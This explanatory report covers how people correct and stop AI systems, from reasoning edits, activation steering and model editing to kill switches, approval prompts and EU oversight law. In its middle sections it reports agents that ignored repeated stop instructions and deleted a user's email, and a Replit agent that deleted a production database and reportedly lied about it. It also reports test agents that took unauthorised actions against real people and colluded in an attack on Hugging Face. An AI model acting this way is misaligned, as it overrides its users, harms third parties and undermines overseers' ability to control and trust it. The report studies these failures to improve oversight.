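*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users edit a model's visible reasoning like a document with tracked changes. Early experiments showed that correcting one step may not change the next. Suppose the first step of a solution is right, the next two are wrong, and the user corrects the second step and asks the model to continue. The text is still so similar to the original that the model may repeat the old third step, although it no longer follows. The paper does not report how often this happened.

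To prevent it, the tool removes most of the text after the edit, hides numbers in the unedited parts and highlights the user's change. A second language model then rewrites the result as a new prompt, which the first model receives instead of the edited reasoning.

The next table shows how often the model got the targeted step right after correction with this method and after correction in conversation.

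| Model | Correction in conversation | Edited and rewritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |

The gain in fully correct solutions after one round was smaller, at 4 to 7 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from discarding the old conversation, since a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse. These models are old by 2026 standards.

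In the large tests, a program with access to the reference solutions made the corrections. Skilled people can do at least as well. On 200 hard problems that the model had first got wrong, students from leading universities brought it to the right answer within four rounds in 172 cases, compared with 150 for the program. A user who cannot find the mistake would do worse. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the model may follow a mistaken edit and invent a justification for it.

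### Adding a direction to the internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, its working state is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable subjects or kinds of behaviour. *Activation steering* adds one of these directions to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original list, *v* is the chosen direction and *α* sets the strength. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3, then h′ = (2, 2, 0.5). The later layers use the new list.

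One way to find *v* is to take the average activations for texts with some property and subtract the average for texts without it. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each of which ideally responds to one idea.

Steering always changes a model's internal activations, but the model can sometimes recover from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant subjects while they answered 38 practical questions. For example, a model might be asked how to organise a closet while being steered towards cookery terms. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92.

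The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, stopped and restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and the final attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. When steered towards body positions while answering a question about probability, it began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The other four models recovered this way less than 1% of the time.

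Even the largest model visibly recovered in only 3.8% of its answers. This figure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

The researchers also found 26 internal features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. When they set all 26 to zero, the recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers. Removing random features did not lower it. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

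Much of the recovery seems to start when the model reads its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an irrelevant answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded, compared with only about half under steering. An instruction in the prompt can also counteract steering. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

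In this experiment the steering was deliberately disruptive, so recovering from it helped the user. A model might also resist helpful steering, because it cannot distinguish a correction from an attack. McKenzie and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Repairing an image model by hand

Steering normally requires code, but Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning practitioners a visual tool for it. They used it to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels. The tool ranked the internal features that had contributed most to a label and let the user rescale them:

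a′ = a(1 + m)

Here *a* is the feature's activity, and the user sets *m* anywhere from −1, which switches the feature off, to 1, which doubles it. Unlike the addition above, this scaling has no effect on a feature that is already inactive.

In one task, text written on the image had misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's prediction towards a lower-status job, such as from doctor to nurse. All eight participants corrected both kinds of error, although only one had used steering before. Most worked mainly by switching features off. Some corrected a prediction without identifying what had caused the error.

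The study shows that people can learn to use steering quickly, but it is weaker evidence that steering is a reliable override. Participants could see the correct label, so they could adjust features until the model predicted it. As with corrections in conversation, this saves little work for someone who already knows the answer unless the repair also works on other images. Each repair in the study applied to only one image. Participants raised this limit and also worried about ripple effects. That worry seems justified because a feature for "woman" was among the main contributors in both tasks, and switching it off everywhere could change many other predictions.

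### Rewriting a stored fact

Steering works only while the added code is running, whereas *model editing* changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every later conversation with that copy of the model. The usual goal is to update one fact and leave the rest alone. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model gives the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language as French, and the edit should make it answer "English".

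The common method has four steps:

1. Find the word and the layer where a change most strongly affects the answer. The word is often the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Record *k*, the model's internal state for that word just before the chosen weights *W*.
3. Search for *m*, a state just after those weights that would make the model answer "English".
4. Calculate a small change Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k ≈ m, while the results for unrelated text stay nearly the same.

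The model might learn only to produce "English" after "Darrieux", because this procedure doesn't require it to take in the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues tested for this by adding the word "not". After a successful edit, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also did the reverse, editing the model to deny that her language is English and then asking what it is.

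They tried nine editing methods on two models, making 2,000 edits for each of four collections of facts. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer after they used MEMIT, which many later methods build on.

| Collection of facts | Statement installed, asked "is" | Statement installed, asked "is not" | Denial installed, asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
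| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Only the first column should be high. On the first three collections, the model usually gave the same answer whether or not the question contained "not". On the fourth, it seldom gave the edited answer after "is not", so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that every method collapsed on every collection. Even on the fourth, though, installing a denial made the model assert the denied answer 43.6% of the time.

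The edit may not be the only cause, since unedited language models can also handle negation badly and may complete "is not" with the word they would give after "is". Blaming the edit for the whole failure would require knowing how often the unedited model does this.

In a second test, which avoids that problem, the researchers asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact questions but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements true. On the other collections, it judged between 14% and 49% of the statements true. A developer who checks an edit only by repeating the original question could easily conclude that the model had learned the new fact.

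### Using a record of interventions to find the fault

When an overseer intervenes, she marks a point where the model went wrong. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used records of such interventions to find the computation behind an error and change it. Despite the title, the records came from a simulated overseer, a fixed rule that was given the right answer to each task. An independent person who checked 60 cases agreed closely with the rule (kappa 0.90).

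In these very small tasks, an agent saw three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and had to act or ask one question. The mistake was asking which draft the user meant when only one was addressed to Sam. The study could only use models that sometimes made this mistake and sometimes acted correctly, and five of 13 model families qualified. Four of the five asked needlessly in 84–90% of clear cases, and Phi-4 did so in 36%.

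For each model, the researchers found a direction *d*, of length 1, that separated the internal states before a needless question from those before an action. They then moved the state to a chosen position *c* along that direction:

h′ = h + (c − h·d)d

The term h·d is the state's original position along *d*. After the change, the position is *c* and the rest of the state is unchanged. The mild dose set *c* to the average position in cases where the model had acted. The strong dose set *c* beyond that average, by the distance between it and the average for cases where the model had asked. If the averages were −4 for asking and 2 for acting, the mild dose would set *c* to 2 and the strong dose to 8.

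| Model | Needless questions removed, mild dose | Needless questions removed, strong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% |

The strong dose worked well even though these cases were new to the procedure. In Qwen, 95% of the changed cases also ended with an action on the right item. Random directions at the same layer removed no questions, but the researchers tested them only with the mild dose, so the strong-dose results lack a fully matched control.

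The effect of steering can vary widely between inputs. The mild dose moved every case to the same position along *d*, yet in four models it changed only 12–20% of the decisions. Models are also more sensitive to some directions than others. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all their features, it was too strong for some and too weak for others. A dose that works on average may therefore have no effect on one request and too strong an effect on another.

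### Why steering did better than an instruction

In four of the five models, the internal state indicated that the request was clear, but the model still responded with a question. The researchers directly altered that part of the state in two models, and the number of questions hardly changed. The fault seemed to lie between detecting a clear request and acting on it, so telling the model that a request was clear might not have helped much.

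The researchers compared steering with a prompt instruction on Qwen, using three sets of 200 new tasks. When they added "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the prompt, the simulated overseer had to step in more often, with interventions rising from 67 to 80, 65 to 66 and 72 to 82. Steering reduced total failures, including those the overseer did not see, from 91 to 24, 86 to 17 and 95 to 16. This is strong evidence for steering in this setting, although it covers one small model and one wording of the instruction.

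Most of the selectivity came from a gate that allowed steering only when the model's internal state indicated both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. Steering suppressed only two to four of about 93 useful questions in each set. In those cases, the model acted on an unclear request, which could do more harm than asking a needless question.

The researchers then tried to make the repair permanent by training small additions to the weights on the overseer's corrections. One version changed only the layers around where steering had worked, and the other changed all layers. To pass, a version had to at least halve the overseer's interventions and workload, lose no more than ten of about 100 useful questions, and preserve the model's general ability.

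| Model | Only the located layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 runs | passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

The targeted edit worked consistently only on Qwen. On Gemma, it removed every question, useful or needless. Ordinary training on the corrections was usually the better choice, even though it made no use of what the researchers had learned about where the decision happens. They wrote down two rules for predicting which version would work on a new model, and both failed.

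The project had begun with a different fault, in which three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again in 45–67% of cases. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the agent's context and found that the program had left out the agent's first question. When they put it back, the fault disappeared in both models they retested. Editing the weights would have taken more work and might have trained the agent never to ask twice, even when it had good reason to.

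## Stopping a software agent that is already acting

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone can correct it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email. It kept deleting until she shut down the program on the computer running it.

### OpenClaw and the deleted email

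Yue was using OpenClaw, one of the two agent frameworks in Mao and colleagues' memory tests. It ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses older parts of the context to make room for new text. The condensed context kept the task of clearing out old email but lost her instruction to wait.

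In her screenshot, she asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing. Over the next three minutes she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent keeps running commands, including one labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her later message telling the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

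This account depends on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200, but her quoted posts give no figure. It is unclear how many she recovered.

Putting the instruction in OpenClaw's memory file might have prevented the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the file's contents effectively survive compaction, and the agent added her rule to it afterwards. That would keep the rule available, though the model would still have to follow it.

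The failure to stop had a different cause. OpenClaw already had a stop command, which worked if the user sent the single word "stop". According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026), someone told Yue this in a reply and added that she might have to repeat the word if several tasks were queued. None of her messages was just that word, which made the magazine's writer wonder whether the story was real. If the program did not recognise her messages as commands, it presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text. The screenshot does not show whether the model read them too late or read them and carried on.

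Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) expanded its list of stop phrases in a test version. The list now includes "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", so two of Yue's messages would have worked. The whole message must still match a phrase, so that a user who writes "stop archiving receipts, but carry on with the rest" doesn't end the job. But someone watching her email disappear may not remember the exact words, and with a stop button she wouldn't need to.

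In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a running service. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites an eWeek report on the case. Yue had time to step in because her agent took several minutes, but a single command can delete a database before anyone can stop it. According to the eWeek headline, the Replit agent also lied about the deletion, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account when working out what to repair.

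### Where a stop can act

A harness is a program, such as OpenClaw, that gives the model its tools. It determines which actions the agent can take, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. A person can therefore stop an agent at several points, and what keeps running may differ in each case.

| Where the stop acts | What the person does | What may continue |
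|---|---|---|
| Model | Tells it to stop | Everything, if the model does not comply |
| Harness | Uses a stop command or ends the program | Commands already running elsewhere |
| Credentials | Cancels the agent's passwords and access keys | Requests that other systems have accepted |
| Network | Cuts the agent's connections | Work on the agent's own machine, and jobs it has already sent out |
| Queued and delegated work | Cancels each job and stops each helper agent | Nothing new, but completed actions remain |

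A message to the model has all the weaknesses of other corrections made in conversation, but it can now arrive sooner in some cases. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for September describe a way to correct ongoing work on some connections without waiting for the model to finish its response.

A user can end the harness without the model's cooperation, but the effect may not last. According to the same release notes, "eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart". This is useful after a crash, but it could also resume a task that the user ended the program to stop, much as MCAS activated again after the 737 MAX pilots interrupted it with the trim switch. It is not clear whether a task that the user stopped on purpose counts as eligible.

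The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Besides ending the agent's process, they may need to restrict its network access and cut its link to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. Without the model, the harness has no source of new decisions, but a command already looping through an inbox could keep running, so they may also need to cut the link to the email account.

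The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any human user's, and credentials that expire as soon as practicable. Staff can then cut off one agent without locking out its owner. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, a security specialist recommends using expiring credentials as a time limit. If an agent's access key lasts 15 minutes, the agent then loses access even if nobody has noticed a problem, unless something renews the key automatically.

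The NCSC's advice also covers Yue's problem with compaction. It warns that an agent may lose important constraints when its context is compressed, and suggests repeating them, but adds that organisations should not rely on prompting alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports similar advice about the safeguards built into models and agent frameworks, and a recommendation to block network connections by default where possible.

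When an operator stops an agent, the work it has delegated is the easiest to overlook. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, imagines a military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The acknowledgement shows only that the order reached the first system, so the operator would need records from the service that moves the shipments to discover that the changes are continuing.

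### A payment that goes through after the agent stops

Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, because the other system already has the instruction.

Suppose an agent starts sending supplier payments to the wrong account at 10:00. It submits one payment a minute to the bank, which holds each for five minutes before releasing the money. A clerk stops the agent at 10:09:30 and then needs two minutes to get the bank to cancel the payments it still holds.

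| Time | Event | Sent to the bank | Paid out | Held by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent sends the first wrong payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10:09:30 | Clerk stops the agent | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10:11:30 | Bank cancels the payments it still holds | 10 | 7 | 3, all cancelled |

Stopping the agent prevented an eleventh payment but had no effect on the first ten. If the clerk had done nothing else, the last of the ten would have gone out at 10:14, four and a half minutes after the agent stopped. Cancelling the agent's credentials would not have stopped these payments either, because the bank had already accepted the instructions.

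The Eurasia Review article treats human intervention as having a deadline. In its simplest form, the condition is:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the action is irreversible

For the first payment, the left side is 11.5 minutes and the right side is five. The clerk could have stopped it by reacting much faster, but if the bank had held payments for 15 minutes, she could have stopped all ten at the same speed. Where an action takes effect faster than anyone can respond, the article recommends limits that people set beforehand and the AI cannot change, such as a cap on the agent's total daily payments.

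Stopping the agent does not reverse the seven completed payments. Someone has to ask for the money back, and the recipient may refuse. Likewise, stopping an agent that has been altering customer records does not restore them. Stopping can even leave a job in a worse state than finishing it would have, for instance if the agent has deleted a supplier's old bank details but not yet entered the new ones.

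Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for scheduled work before they restart anything. They can do this only if they know which systems the agent could reach. Making the agent's actions reversible also helps, for example by having it move emails to a folder that nobody can empty for a month.

### How a UK institute ended its test runs

Stopping agents at the level of machines and accounts worked quickly on 28 July 2026. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which agents tried to solve a cyber security challenge. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer refused.

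On the morning of 28 July, the security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. They had ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI controlled both the machines and its staff's access to the models, so stopping the runs did not depend on any agent obeying an instruction.

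The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, however, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. Detecting the activity took far longer than stopping it. A monitor that caught the first unauthorised action might have led to a shutdown days earlier, compared with the minutes that a faster shutdown process would have saved.

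The conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm, but it considers several cases near misses because outsiders' caution prevented worse results.

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left online. One agent had published material that later agents found and used. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to remove what remained and notify the people involved. It also began introducing live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and on 1 October it published an update about its security changes and the work still to be done.

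Under an OpenAI rule reported by Gulf News, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is still much longer than the few minutes in Yue's screenshot, and the rule applies only after a monitor raises an alert.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test whether it can stop an agent before it needs to. The Homeland Security Newswire article proposes a "stand-down drill" that agents would have to pass before getting access to real systems. In the drill, staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything.

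The drill must include all the agents that work together. The article cites an incident in July as the reason, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. Testing agents one at a time would not show what happens when others can continue a stopped agent's work.

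The Eurasia Review article also recommends that staff withdraw permission halfway through a task, time how long every connected process takes to stop, and confirm the result from records that the agent cannot alter. They should also practise doing the essential work without the agent, since an organisation that cannot manage without the agent will hesitate to stop it.

According to the article, an average stopping time can hide a dangerous delay. Suppose 99 of 100 drills stop everything in two seconds and the other takes ten minutes. The average is about eight seconds, which sounds safe, but in the slow drill the payment agent above could have sent another ten payments.

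Drills are still a proposal, and no published results show how much they help. They can also test only the connections that staff know about. Even so, if Yue had run a drill while she was still using an inbox that did not matter, she would probably have learned that an ordinary request to stop was unreliable.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. The U.S. Congress record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an emergency button. Neither bill appears to have become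 law by early October.

The House bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from running
- cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts
- shut the system down entirely

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

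The bill's definition of a serious incident may be too narrow. It includes interference with an instruction to shut down, but excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in a cyber security test. A company could argue that the exclusion covers such an attack, and the government could reply that an attack on another company's systems is no longer part of a test. The duty to maintain a shutdown ability would apply either way.

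One of the practical objections IT Brew reports comes from a security executive, who compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet. This is a strong argument against a single switch for all AI, but the bill asks each company to control only its own service. Independent copies are the harder problem because, as Gulf News points out, a provider that shuts down its service does not stop versions of the model that other people run.

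A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or utilities that depend on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider this risk, along with milder measures such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version. It is less clear about who should order a shutdown when a business uses the software, since the vendor and the customer's technology chief may both have grounds to decide. The bill would not have helped Yue much either. A company-wide shutdown is out of proportion to a problem in one person's inbox, and the company would have had to learn of the problem within minutes to suspend her account in time.

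### Approval prompts

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for the user's permission before it acts, so there is nothing to undo if the user refuses. Yue had asked for this, but her request existed only as text in the model's context. If the harness itself had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, compaction could not have removed the requirement.

People may still press the button without looking. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The number of prompts grows with the number of agents. If each agent asks for permission every five minutes and each request takes 45 seconds to check properly, five agents require 45 minutes of checking every hour, and ten require 90.

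Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured in a working product. Developers may treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well and use them in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour smooth summaries over ones that help people notice problems.

More broadly, they claim that overseeing AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. They cite reports by developers who feel distant from the code they review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The essay evidence is weak support for lasting damage to overseers, because writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. The case for fatigue is stronger because it fits the evidence on automation bias.

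One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but a person too tired to read a prompt is unlikely to read a longer one.

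They suggest reserving prompts for decisions that need human judgement and letting programs check the rest. For example, an email agent might search and label messages freely but need approval to delete more than ten. They also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together. This suits draft code, which the user can discard, but it suits payments only if the agent prepares the whole batch and sends nothing until the user approves.

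A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped checking, for the same reason that a low override rate proved little about the Polish clerks. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing whether users still check by planting known errors among the requests. If a supervisor approves 99% of requests but catches only eight of 20 planted errors, she is probably missing many real ones too, although real errors may be easier or harder to spot. Employers could use the results to decide when she needs a break or to judge her performance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

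## What the law requires of human oversight, and whether it can work

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that a computer alone had ended three drivers' work for Uber, although Uber said two employees had made the final decision in each case. European law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so companies and public agencies have a reason to put a person at the end of the process. The law then has to define how much that person must contribute, and it may require something few reviewers can do.

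### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber's software applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. When the software flagged a driver, the case went to two members of Uber's risk team. They were instructed to examine facts beyond the software's findings, and both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. As written, this procedure was a fairly demanding check, since neither the software nor a single employee could remove a driver.

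Four drivers who had lost their accounts relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Deactivation clearly had such effects, since it ended the drivers' contracts and cost them income. Whether the decisions were "solely" automated was harder to settle. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reproduces a statement in which Uber said a lower court had earlier accepted that the decisions were based on human review.

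The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not shown:

- how the employees had influenced the decisions
- what qualifications and knowledge the employees had
- that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

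Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, records this as a rejection of Uber's human-in-the-loop defence. But the defence succeeded against the fourth driver, because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

The ruling therefore depended on what Uber could prove. The court did not establish how often the employees disagreed with the software, or whether the three drivers had committed fraud. An interview is imperfect evidence of a real check, because an employee can listen to a driver and change nothing, but it can supply facts that the software lacks. Such information also seems to have helped Allegheny's call workers and the better bail judges.

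In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the explanations that the appeal court had required, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations. The fine was for having no human review, whereas the 2023 case was about the quality of a review. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

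Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may use a solely automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

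European data protection authorities have issued guidelines on how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber rulings, the involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018), a paper on designing software for human reviewers, cites regulatory guidance that this person must also not "routinely apply" the model's output.

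In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a case in which one company produced a credit score and another decided whether to lend. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

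The court applied Article 22 in three steps:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met whatever the bank's staff did later.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

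The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. It read the law this way mainly because the opposite reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so the article applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

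A lender can't avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal. But the judgment sets no threshold for how strongly the lender must rely on the score. If a bank refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants, its staff may be following the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same conclusion. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the staff would have decided with a different score or none. The fault in Allegheny and the trial in Dane County provided such evidence, but most organisations have never collected any.

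Human involvement can also reduce what the affected person is entitled to know. In 2021 a Dutch court for the first time required a company, the taxi platform Ola, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The 2023 appeal rulings supported such explanations, including the factors used and their general weight, but only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person decides. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 required an explanation of a partly automated decision. Under the appeal rulings, a driver may learn less about the software that flagged him because somebody reviewed the flag, even if the flag largely determined the outcome. SCHUFA reduces this problem only if the software's output was influential enough to count as the decision itself.

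Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a foundation's claim, in a newer collective action, that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. No court has yet accepted this claim. If one did, Uber could hardly have a person consider every fare before the trip began, so it would probably need to rely on one of the article's exceptions or set pay differently.

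### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants and banks use to assess credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that allows the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

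- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The fourth item covers several acts. If a system ranks job applicants, a recruiter can leave it switched off for an unusual post, disregard the ranking and read all the applications herself, or override it by interviewing someone ranked near the bottom. If the system has already sent a rejection, she has to reverse it, which may be impossible once someone else has the post. The right to reverse an output is therefore of little use unless the employer delays the output's effects long enough for someone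 to exercise that right.

The last item also requires a stop to leave the system in a "safe state". When the pilots of Ethiopian 302 cut the power to the stabiliser, they stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. A stop button that left a high-risk system in a comparable condition would not meet this requirement.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber also had two reviewers, so having two reviewers is not enough to show that they check anything.

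Providers can satisfy much of Article 14 without showing that overseers catch errors. For example, they must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a caseworker who knows about the bias may still approve a wrong score because she has three minutes for each case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that it is unclear what providers must do about the bias. It also argues that, after SCHUFA, a decision can still count as solely automated under the GDPR even if the system meets the AI Act's requirements. An employer could buy a compliant system, train its recruiters and still break Article 22 if the ranking in practice determines who gets an interview.

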